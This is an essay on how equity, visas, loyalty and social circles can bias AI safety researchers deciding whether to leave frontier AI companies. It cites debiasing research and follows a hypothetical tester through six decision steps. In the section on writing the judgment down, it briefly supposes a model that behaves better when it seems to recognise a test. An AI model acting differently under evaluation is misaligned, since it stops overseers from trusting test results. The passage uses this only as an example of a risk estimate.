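Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he described how the staff's shared beliefs had affected his own.

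Zarkesh argues that Anthropic builds frontier models largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He thinks this gives its staff an incentive to think badly of competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI, because thinking well of them would weaken the company's reason for building the models. He felt this himself. He had been proud of his work, and as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's worries, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his work had done harm. His colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning, but they shared his biases, which made those biases hard for him to recognise. He was already questioning the company's effect on the world before he left, but he saw the full extent of his "motivated reasoning" only afterwards.

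While still at Anthropic, Zarkesh called its culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). But he hadn't yet seen that the distrust there might be turning important partners into enemies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned soon after him, told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

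The suspicion may be justified. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together because they thought it took safety too lightly. Thomas describes the company as "peppered" with the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest, and argues that its leaders would struggle to deceive a staff like that about their intentions. He has a point, but a newcomer to such a company hears about OpenAI's faults from people she respects and rarely hears OpenAI's side from anyone who works there.

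It is also hard to know what changed Zarkesh's mind. Being away from the company may have let him see an old bias. But he also had hundreds of conversations over three months with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and he may have absorbed their views as he had once absorbed his colleagues'. He says the conversations made him surer of the doubts that had led him to leave, though anyone who had given up such a job would hope to find that. But the letter also credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run.

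A chief executive can strengthen shared beliefs without silencing anyone. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic's staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Staff may be free to disagree with him, but they will still hear the case for the company's strategy more often than the case against it, and probably better argued.

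Before he joined, Carlsmith thought the company might turn out to be an echo chamber, and he was glad that he had already published his main views on AI risk. Like the players in the lawsuit experiment who predicted the judge's award before they had a side, he had recorded his judgment before joining. But he wouldn't promise never to move towards his new colleagues' views, because they might be right.

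### Status and inside knowledge

A researcher at a frontier company may use a new model months before the public does, so she can judge its dangers better than almost any outsider. Within a year of resigning, much of what she knows will be out of date. This is a good reason to stay if she uses the knowledge to make the model safer.

Inside knowledge can also make people worse at listening to those who lack it. In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about the secret information he would soon receive as national security adviser. Ellsberg said that Kissinger would at first feel like a fool for not having known it, and would then think everyone without access was a fool. Eventually he would stop learning from such people, because he would always wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg had seen this happen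 to his colleagues and to himself. Pilar could similarly dismiss a critic because he has never seen her company's unreleased model, even if his argument is about competition between companies and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Status gives some researchers influence over their employers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. They would have had much less influence as former employees.

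A researcher who stays to change her colleagues' minds also listens to them all day. She will remember the arguments she won but may not notice how much her own views have changed.

### Loyalty

If Pilar resigned, her friends would have to run her tests as well as their own, perhaps in the middle of a launch. They might also take her departure as an accusation. She has good reason to care about both, and some reason to stay if she has promised to finish a piece of work. Most research on loyalty concerns people who report wrongdoing, which is harsher on colleagues than resigning.

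*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with paid online volunteers. In the first, 83 people read about seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They rated how likely they would be to report the offender, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average rating was 5.3 if the offender was a stranger, 4.5 if a close friend and 4.3 if a close relative.

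In the next study, 142 people first wrote three short essays. Half argued that it is more important to be just than to be loyal, and half argued the reverse. They then rated the same offences:

| Offender | After writing in favour of fairness | After writing in favour of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Close relative | 4.44 | 3.56 |

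The essays made almost no difference to answers about strangers but a clear difference to answers about friends and relatives. When Waytz and his colleagues repeated the study with 151 new people, the gap for friends was 0.5, down from 0.7. Years in a company where everyone talks about sticking together might have a larger effect than a few minutes of writing, though the participants were answering questions about imaginary crimes.

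Another of the studies came closer to real behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. They could recommend barring that person from future studies and report a breach of the rules. Their average score for doing so was 4.36 out of 7 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group. They had never met the person they were judging, so friendship can't explain the difference.

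In the remaining study, some of the 135 participants had to recall a time they reported someone they knew, and the others a time they could have but didn't. Independent readers found that fairness had played a part in 72% of the decisions to report and 5% of the decisions not to, while loyalty had played a part in 23% and 49% respectively. People may well have revised their reasons since, because being loyal is more pleasant to remember than being scared.

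In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used a 2010 survey of American federal employees to study whistleblowing in real workplaces. The government invited 71,970 people to take the survey and 42,020 answered. About 3,800 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The researchers compared the 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with the 1,312 who had not reported it to anyone.

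One of the 14 factors built from the survey questions measured concern for people outside the employee's own group. Another, called loyalty, measured worry that a report would harm the agency's reputation, get someone in trouble or damage relations with co-workers. Each extra point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of reporting by 32%. Each extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, lowered them by about 12%. In this sample, 57% had reported. For an employee with a 57% chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise that chance to 64%, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to 54%.

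The effect of loyalty is therefore modest, and it became only marginally significant once the analysis controlled for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing. Respondents also answered the question about loyalty after deciding whether to report, so some who kept quiet may have cited loyalty because it was the most respectable explanation. Three-fifths of the cases involved waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may feel much less bound by loyalty than an official who has noticed a badly run contract, although Pilar, unlike most such officials, can't point to a broken rule.

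Close colleagues can also encourage people to speak. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, which also used data on federal employees, found that members of a close-knit group were more willing to report a wrongdoer from outside it, because they expected their colleagues to support them. Pilar's friends might therefore make it easier for her to object to a decision by the company's leaders, but harder to say that the team's tests are inadequate.

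Loyalties can also conflict. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalty to a narrow group, such as their team, and loyalty to a wider one they also belong to. They suggest that an organisation could make it easier to speak up by drawing attention to the wider group. That might work less well at a frontier AI company. Many of its staff already believe they are working for humanity, so they may see loyalty to humanity as a reason to stay.

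### Partners and housemates

People who work together in AI safety often live together too. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A researcher who lives with colleagues can't get away from work in the evening, and a quarrel at work could force her to move out.

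A partner at the same company also keeps the household's money tied to it. If the share price halved, Hamid would lose $7 million as an employee but about $2 million after resigning. If his wife had an identical grant and stayed, his resignation would reduce the couple's possible loss only from $14 million to about $9 million. She would also have to face her colleagues after he criticised the company in public, which might well worry him more than the money.

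Partners can make quitting easier too. A second salary helps, and if Pilar married someone with his own H-1B visa, she could apply to stay in the country as his dependant and write without pay. If he were her dependant instead, he would have to leave the country or find another status when she did.

A partner with no connection to AI can notice that Pilar has sounded different since she joined the company, and he has no professional reason to keep quiet about it, but he can't tell her whether she is right about the model.

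### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving no examples. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter saying they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss him. Altman was back by that Wednesday.

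Many OpenAI employees had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a sale earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the offer in doubt.

Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees, who had the most influence and the most money to lose, had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on the Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff believed the company would collapse unless he returned. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, others loved their team or cared about the work, and people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. Toner's account isn't neutral, because the board's decision would look worse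 if staff simply thought Altman was a good chief executive. But Aschenbrenner's claim that he fell out of favour for not signing fits what she said about fear.

The staff also had honest reasons to back Altman. The board had removed a popular leader without offering evidence that anyone could check, and it named two interim chief executives in three days. Even someone with no stock could have concluded that the directors were wrecking the company, and in their letter, employees called the directors incapable of overseeing it. A law firm later reviewed the affair for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

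The tender offer can't have been the main reason for everyone. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around half of the 770 had joined that year and probably had little or no vested stock to sell. Fewer than 70 people didn't sign, so even if all of them were newcomers, more than 80% of newcomers did. These newcomers had much less to gain from the tender offer than longer-serving staff, though they may have been thinking of what their grants would be worth later.

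Peer pressure is hard to rule out as a reason people signed the OpenAI letter supporting Altman. Once 500 colleagues had signed, adding a name carried little risk, and a missing name was easy to notice. If 600 people backed Altman sincerely and 100 signed because everyone else had, the list would look the same as if all 700 had been sincere. A secret ballot would have relieved the pressure from colleagues, but people could still have voted with the tender offer in mind.

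The episode also shows that a researcher who would never leave her team behind might resign within a day if the whole team were going. Microsoft had promised the staff jobs at matching pay, so they could have kept both their incomes and their colleagues. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group. But in both cases the destination was another company that would build frontier models, and universities and nonprofits will rarely offer a whole team a similar opportunity.

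### Friends who want a researcher to leave

Some campaigners believe that nobody should work at a frontier AI company in any role. A researcher with friends among these campaigners can face as much pressure from outside the company as her colleagues face from inside. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, one commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, and another asked how much he had earned in each job. A third wrote that something had gone wrong when a person "cares more about money than survival of the human race". Other commenters welcomed the move.

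The critics may be right, and a friend who says so openly may be helping the researcher, but she needs to separate the argument from her fear of losing the friend. Suppose Pilar's outside friends push her estimate up by a quarter, about as much as taking a side moved predictions in the lawsuit experiment. The same push would raise a colleague's unbiased estimate from 8% to 10%. If her limit were also one in ten, she would resign, and the company would lose a tester who should have stayed by her own standards.

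Condemnation can also make a researcher less likely to quit. *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* notes that the leaders of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, don't go to Anthropic's house parties. If Pilar's friends in the Pause AI circle also stop inviting her, she will see more of her colleagues and hear fewer arguments for leaving.

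Departures by people she knows may affect a researcher more than anything strangers write. Within days of Coxon's resignation in September 2026, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were moving into independent safety research. Benton had managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026).

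There is evidence from other industries that quitting can spread. In *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Will Felps and colleagues studied 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers were looking for other jobs, even after allowing for their own attitudes to the work. Still, three departures close together don't prove that one caused another, because the researchers may have reacted to the same events or made up their minds months earlier.

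A researcher can have good reasons to quit after a friend does. The friend may have shown that someone will fund independent work, or he may have made it worthwhile to object from inside the company. She may also miss him and find her job worse without him. None of these reasons is new evidence about how dangerous the model is. If he resigned because of a test result she hasn't seen, that result is new evidence, and she should ask him what his confidentiality agreement lets him say about it.

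People who resign sometimes try to persuade others to follow. Fortune (2026) described employees who were "breaking ranks" and asking former colleagues to consider whether they still wanted to work on the technology. A colleague who admires them may feel that she needs an excuse to stay, even if her job is to find faults in models before release.

Public praise adds to the attraction. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected invitations from podcasts and news programmes, so he could hardly have been seeking that attention. Anyone who has seen the response to his letter and to Coxon's post can now expect it, and might find resigning more attractive because of it. People who stay can win praise too. When Coxon's colleagues backed him, Curi called it "a remarkable show of internal solidarity".

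## Checking one's own judgment before deciding

Stock, pay, a visa and friends can all shift a researcher's judgment without her noticing, so she learns little by asking herself whether they have. Suppose 90% of researchers whose stock hasn't affected their views notice no influence, and 80% of those whose stock has affected their views also notice none. Pilar thinks she is equally likely to be in either group. If she looks for an influence and finds none, the probability that her stock has affected her views falls only from 50% to 47%.

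People seem to be bad at detecting their own biases. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with a total of 969 people. Most participants rated how prone they and the average person were to eight biases, such as acting from self-interest. They rated themselves as much less biased, by about one standard deviation. The gap was only a third as large for failings that people can watch themselves commit, such as procrastinating. Chandrashekar and colleagues also cite research on doctors, who thought gifts from drug companies strongly affected their peers' judgment but not their own.

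Scientific training doesn't stop people from overlooking their own biases. In the survey *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought the risk of bias was much lower in their own studies than in other people's. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers.

Admitting that one's method is biased may not help either. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) had people rate paintings using a method that the participants themselves recognised as biased. Their ratings were biased, yet they still claimed to be fairly objective. In one experiment, participants predicted beforehand how biased the method would make them, and felt more objective after using it than they had expected.

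The same applies to a colleague who can't wait to leave. She may sincerely feel that she is acting only on the evidence when she is also exhausted or has begun to imagine the interviews. She may believe in her own objectivity even more easily than Pilar does, because giving up money feels like proof of good faith.

Knowing about self-serving bias isn't enough to correct it. In earlier work on the motorcycle lawsuit, Babcock and colleagues told players about the bias, and this made no difference to their predictions. The players expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

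### Six steps

A researcher has a better chance if she follows a procedure that makes her consider things she would otherwise skip:

1. Write down a judgment of the company's conduct before looking at the money.
2. State the strongest case against the way you are leaning.
3. Ask what you would advise a stranger with no shares to do.
4. Ask whether you would join the company today on the same facts.
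5. Consult people with no stake in either answer.
6. Add the personal costs openly, as a separate item.

The evidence covers the individual steps rather than the whole sequence, and most of it comes from students and volunteers. It is strongest for the second step and weakest for the fourth.

### Writing the judgment down

Pilar should write down her judgment as a number, with the date and her reasons. For example, she could write, "There is a one in five chance that releasing this model on the current schedule will lead to serious harm, because it behaves better when it seems to recognise a test." She can check that again in March, which she couldn't do with "The company is mostly responsible." She should also note what the company has done, such as whether it delayed a release when testers asked. If her reasons include confidential results, the full note has to stay at work.

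This step is supported by the lawsuit players who predicted the award before they were assigned a side and showed no self-serving bias. But as Babcock and colleagues point out, people in a real accident know from the start whether they are the victim. Pilar's note won't be neutral either, but it will record her view that day, so she can see later whether it has changed.

If Pilar's number changes in the spring and her list of evidence doesn't, something other than evidence probably changed the number. The note can also bias her towards her old number, because people's estimates tend to shift towards a figure they have just considered, which psychologists call anchoring. If she finds a mistake in her main test and still writes one in five, the note may have anchored her.

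### Arguing the other side

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that anchoring weakened when people gave reasons why the anchor was wrong. In 1997, Babcock and colleagues had tried a similar remedy for self-serving bias with 98 MBA students, who played the lawsuit in pairs. After reading the file, the players in 23 pairs received a short warning that people often overlook the weak points in their own case, and then had to list the weak points in theirs. The other 26 pairs made their predictions without the warning or the list.

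| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' prediction minus defendants' | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 17 of 26 | 22 of 23 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is a large effect for a few minutes of writing, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few pairs. Going by the published standard errors, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. The warning also told plaintiffs that awards often fall below their expectations, and told defendants that awards often exceed theirs, so some players may just have moved their predictions in the direction it suggested. But telling players about the bias had no effect by itself, so the list probably accounts for some of the reduction.

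In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) also found that considering the opposite corrected bias better than an instruction to be as fair as possible. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Pilar can apply the idea to each piece of evidence by asking whether she would have searched a test's design for faults if the result had been reassuring.

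Considering the opposite doesn't always have a large effect. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which people judged a supplier after seeing a high starting figure. Those who considered the opposite put the chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for the others, and the two groups rated its service almost the same.

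The method may also work for the wrong reason. A review of debiasing research, *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggests that people who consider an alternative may simply average it with their first view. If Pilar compares her one in five with a colleague's one in a hundred and settles on one in ten, she has halved her estimate without learning anything about the model. She can check for this by naming the argument that changed her mind and how far it moved her estimate. If she can't, she should go back to one in five.

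Pilar might also write a weak version of the other side's argument. The best test is to show it to someone who holds that view and ask what is missing. If she leans towards leaving, that person should be a thoughtful colleague who has decided to stay.

### Advising a stranger

People seem to reason better about problems that aren't theirs. Grossmann and Kross ran three experiments with 693 people for *Exploring Solomon's paradox* (2014). According to the University of Michigan's *How to give ourselves advice as good as we give others* (2014), participants thought about either their own or someone else's relationship conflict, such as a spouse's affair with a close friend. They reasoned more wisely about the other person's conflict. When Grossmann and Kross told people to consider their own problem from a distance, the difference disappeared.

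"Wisely" here means admitting the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise, expecting circumstances to change and considering other points of view. It doesn't mean the advice was correct. Researchers have repeated the result with several Western groups, but *Awe and Wise Reasoning* argues that the result may depend on culture. In places where people treat a friend's troubles almost as their own, imagining a friend may not create much distance.

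According to the review *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people are less prone to underestimate how long a task will take when someone else has to do it. If Pilar has been telling herself that she will need six months to fix the company's testing from inside, she might ask how long a stranger would need.

Pilar can easily bias this step by giving the stranger her own parents, visa and mortgage until she gets the answer she wants. The stranger should have her job and her evidence but no shares. She should write the advice beside her own plan, because comparing them directly may help. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports that people rated their own lives as less predictable than other people's, but that this difference mostly went away when they rated both together. If she would tell the stranger to go but plans to stay herself, she needs to say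 what accounts for the difference. Her parents might be the reason, but if she can only say "it's complicated", that suggests the step has failed.

### Joining today

Pilar doesn't have to decide anything to keep her job, so she could stay for years without choosing to. Asking herself whether she would join today makes staying a choice. She should consider the pay a new recruit would get now, not the grant she received when the shares were cheap, and use everything she has learned about the company since.

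Someone eager to leave can reverse the question and ask whether she would feel relieved if she had resigned last month and the company now offered her the job back.

The reasoning behind this step is sound, but the evidence for it is indirect. Leaving also isn't simply the reverse of joining, because Pilar has half-finished tests and colleagues who rely on her, which a recruit wouldn't have. She could reasonably refuse to join today and still stay until the tests are done. A no is suspect if the only things keeping her are ones she would be embarrassed to write down. A yes is suspect if it changes to a no when she disregards the old grant.

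### Consulting people with no stake

A colleague with shares has a stake in Pilar's decision, and so do a recruiter from a rival and a friend who campaigns against the company. Asking them to declare these interests, as many people would, can make their advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, using 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others guessed each jar's value after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, with a written suggestion from an adviser. Guessers were paid more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were too, but the rest were paid more if the guess was too high. For half of these conflicted advisers, the rules required that the guesser be told about the adviser's incentive.

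| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Guessers trusted the suggestions less, but their guesses moved only about $2.50 further from them. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. But individual guesses were more scattered, so the typical error was larger.

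Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice. Others may have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations further.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment in which 261 people worked with real houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,500. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 if the conflict was kept secret and $255,394 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. The same pairs worked together for four rounds, so an adviser who exaggerated risked losing the other person's trust.

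Researchers still disagree about disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that disclosure helped in some experiments, but argue that it works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain isn't neutral, since he helped run the experiments with the most pessimistic results. But his objection fits Pilar's case well, because her colleagues aren't lying on purpose.

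Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) describes people who trust an adviser less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to do what the adviser wants. If one of Pilar's friends says, "I've got ten million in this place, so ignore me if you like," Pilar may feel that ignoring him would imply he is corrupt.

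Pilar should still ask potential advisers about their interests, because she needs that information to choose a disinterested one. But she shouldn't assume that declaring an interest removes the bias. The same probably applies to her own notes. If she writes "my stock may be biasing me" at the top of the page, she may feel that she has dealt with the problem and then argue more freely for staying.

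A former supervisor or a safety engineer from another industry might be a good person to check her reasoning, provided that they hold no AI shares and don't mind which way she decides. They can judge whether her reasons support her conclusion, but not whether her figure of one in five is right, because they can't see the confidential results. She should give them both sides of the argument without revealing which way she leans.

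Asking other people doesn't check a researcher's judgment if she picks those who will agree with her, or keeps asking until someone gives her permission. To test whether she has picked people who will agree, she can write down each person's likely answer before asking. If she predicts every answer correctly, she hasn't learned much.

### Adding the personal costs

Pilar should wait until this point to work out what she would lose by resigning. Her $6 million in stock would be worth about $3 million after tax. She should also list the visa, her parents, her friends and anything she would rather not admit, such as enjoying the status. Then she can decide openly how much risk to other people these things justify.

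*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* says many studies have found that people decide more accurately when they break a problem into parts. This supports the approach in general, but it doesn't show that anyone can keep $3 million from affecting a probability estimate on the same page. A sudden wish to revisit the first step is the warning sign. If Pilar totals the costs on Sunday and one in five seems a bit alarmist to her on Monday, she should keep that estimate until she has new evidence.

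### Pilar leans towards leaving, and stays

Suppose two of Pilar's three friends have just resigned. She hasn't had a free weekend since September, her estimate has risen to one in three, and she wants to quit on Friday.

In her note from the summer, she put the chance of serious harm at 20%, based on the same evidence she has today. She can't name anything that justifies her higher estimate now, so she returns to 20%. In the case for staying, she writes that the release vote is five weeks away and that her likely replacement has never objected to a launch. She guesses that staying to argue would lower the chance of serious harm to 19%, while resigning would hardly change it.

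A researcher thinking of quitting would advise a stranger in her position to take a week off, then finish the test that could show whether the model's odd behaviour comes from how the team built the experiment. She would take her testing job again today, but not one training the next model. She also talks to her old supervisor in Madrid and to a retired aircraft inspector. She expects the inspector to tell her to quit, but he asks who would sign the test report if she left.

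The personal considerations all favour staying, but she had already concluded that she should stay before she counted them. She stays even though she still puts the risk at one in five, above the one in ten she once set as her limit. The weakest part of her reasoning is her estimate that staying lowers the risk by one percentage point, because anyone who wants to feel useful may guess too high. If the company ignores her objections at the vote, she should lower that estimate.

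### Pilar leans towards staying, and leaves

Suppose Pilar's estimate has drifted down to 5% and she feels calm about her job. In her note from the summer, she put it at 20%. She finds two reassuring arguments to explain the change, but nobody has tested either one. She gives them some weight and writes down 15%.

The case against staying is stronger than she expected. The company has released two models over her team's objections, and it cites the team's work whenever someone questions its safety. Her presence may be reassuring people without making the models safer. She would tell a stranger with no shares to take the job a small nonprofit has offered, and she wouldn't join the company today.

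Her supervisor surprises her by saying that her 15% estimate is too high, because serious harm would require several safeguards to fail together. She checks this, partly agrees and lowers her estimate to 12%. She had predicted that the inspector would think she should leave, and he does, so she gives his answer less weight.

Then she considers how quitting would affect her. She sends her parents $3,000 a month, which the nonprofit's salary would cover. The $3 million would mostly buy a bigger house and an earlier retirement, and she wouldn't try to convince someone with nothing to gain that those justify running a 12% risk. The nonprofit's lawyer starts work on her visa, and about eight weeks later she hands in her notice. With ill parents and no vested shares, she might reasonably have stayed despite the same 12% risk.

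### Savings and living costs

A researcher can follow every step, decide to leave and then find that she can't afford to. She can prevent this by keeping her regular spending low long before she has any doubts about staying.

Suppose two researchers each earn a salary of $400,000 and keep $200,000 after tax. One spends $14,000 a month and the other $7,000. After a year, the first has saved $32,000, enough for just over two months without pay. The second has saved $116,000, enough for more than 16 months. Her savings last about seven times as long because she has saved more and spends less each month. She could also live comfortably on a nonprofit salary of $200,000, which leaves about $11,000 a month after tax, while the first researcher would run short every month.

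Fixed costs matter most because a researcher can't cut them quickly. She can cancel a holiday immediately, but selling a house or moving a child to another school takes months. A mortgage she can pay only if her next grant vests is particularly risky, since it makes her depend on a bonus. Her savings should be in cash or in investments that don't depend on AI companies. She can't pay rent with shares she can't sell, and their value may fall just when she wants to leave. A visa holder should also set aside money for a lawyer and a move abroad.

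Some critics think no precaution is enough. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told staff at frontier AI companies to quit, arguing that one employee can't change a company of a thousand people and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". One commenter on the post suggested that people who take these jobs anyway should live well below their salary, save most of the rest and keep enough friends outside the company, but thought it possible that nothing would work. Another wrote that Elmore's view that people inevitably get corrupted didn't match their impression.

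Savings probably do more for a researcher's freedom to act than for her judgment. People can favour their own side even with no money at stake, so Pilar could have five years' expenses in the bank and still be too easily reassured by her own team. Savings also make it easier to resign on impulse, so a researcher who has them needs the six steps more.

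## Refusing, selling or giving away equity

A researcher with low living costs can cope if the share price falls, but she still gains when it rises. To reduce that gain, she has to own less stock, by refusing it, selling it or giving it to charity. These options differ in how they affect what she would lose by resigning and how much her wealth depends on the share price.

### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's equity

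Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. In the post announcing his move, he wrote that the technology had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. In a reply, Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity.

Scholl thought that someone in Carlsmith's position should make sure beforehand that he wouldn't lose a huge sum if his own work suggested that a model was unsafe to train or release. Similarly, auditors may not own shares in a company whose accounts they check, however honest they are. Ideally, Scholl added, people who influence risk assessments would also sell their shares in other companies that depend on AI. He admitted that this is hard when AI affects the whole stock market, and he worried more about employees' shares in their own company, because they can influence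 its share price most.

His argument is strongest when the evidence is unclear. As someone replied in the same discussion, people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when so much is ambiguous.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could distort his beliefs, he wrote, and even if it didn't, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. He accepted that refusing the stock would largely solve this, but he decided to take it for now because it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and the rest would give him security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and money for his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish but gave them weight anyway.

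This position is respectable because Carlsmith made his private reasons public, where anyone could judge them, and planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or the shares lost value. He also promised to keep thinking about it and to give up the equity later if that seemed right.

That promise is the weak part, because Carlsmith will review the decision after working among Anthropic's staff, and possibly when far more money is at stake. Someone who hesitated to refuse a grant like Hamid's when it was worth $2 million would now have to refuse $14 million. Carlsmith would be better protected if he had written down in advance what would make him give up the equity, such as being asked to approve a release.

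Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who thinks social pressure distorts judgment far more than stock does, defended keeping equity. He believes that his equity has little effect on his decisions and that the good he can do with the money is worth the risk. When he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money, he doesn't notice himself thinking about his shares. He also says that if money drove his decisions, he would put much more effort into reducing his tax bill.

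The point about tax is better evidence than the point about his thoughts because it concerns something he does, but it still isn't very strong, since plenty of people who care about money neglect their taxes. The agents in the valuation experiment greatly underestimated their own bias, and they would have sounded just as sincere as he does.

Raymond Arnold accepted that colleagues' beliefs might bias a researcher more than equity does, but still thought she should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting their influence. He would ask the same of pessimists about AI, though he held people to a higher standard if their company's product might destroy the world.

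Arnold is right that a small bias can matter even beside a large one. Suppose a researcher's unbiased estimate of the danger is 13%, and she would quit if her estimate were above 10%. Her friends might lower it to 10.5%, and her stock might lower it further to 9.5%. She stays, but she would have quit without the stock, even though her friends had more than twice the effect. Thomas could reply that she should deal with the larger influence first, but she can sign away a grant in an afternoon, and it's much harder to stop being influenced by her friends.

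Participants also discussed how other people would see the choice. One commenter thought that an insider's warning might persuade colleagues more if he could say that it would hurt his own shares as well as theirs. The same commenter thought that owning no shares would be better for persuading the public, because many people believe that companies talk about extinction to attract business. Another participant doubted that refusing the stock would improve Carlsmith's judgment, but agreed that perhaps he should have refused it for the sake of his credibility.

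### Refusing the stock

Pilar has $4 million in vested shares and $6 million that will vest if she stays two more years. If she gave up the unvested $6 million, she could resign without losing any stock. If the share price then halved, she would lose $2 million instead of $5 million.

Giving up the grant costs her nothing if she resigns next week, because she would have forfeited it anyway, but about $3 million after tax if she stays for the two years. Refusing is therefore most expensive for people who will stay and keep testing models, even though their judgment most needs protecting.

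Refusing equity can also make a researcher less independent. As Carlsmith pointed out, someone paid only a salary may avoid annoying people to keep it. Pilar has her vested shares to fall back on, but a new recruit who refused equity and had no savings might be more afraid of losing her job than a colleague with $5 million in the bank.

Nor would refusing make Pilar neutral, because she would still have her employer, her team and her professional reputation.

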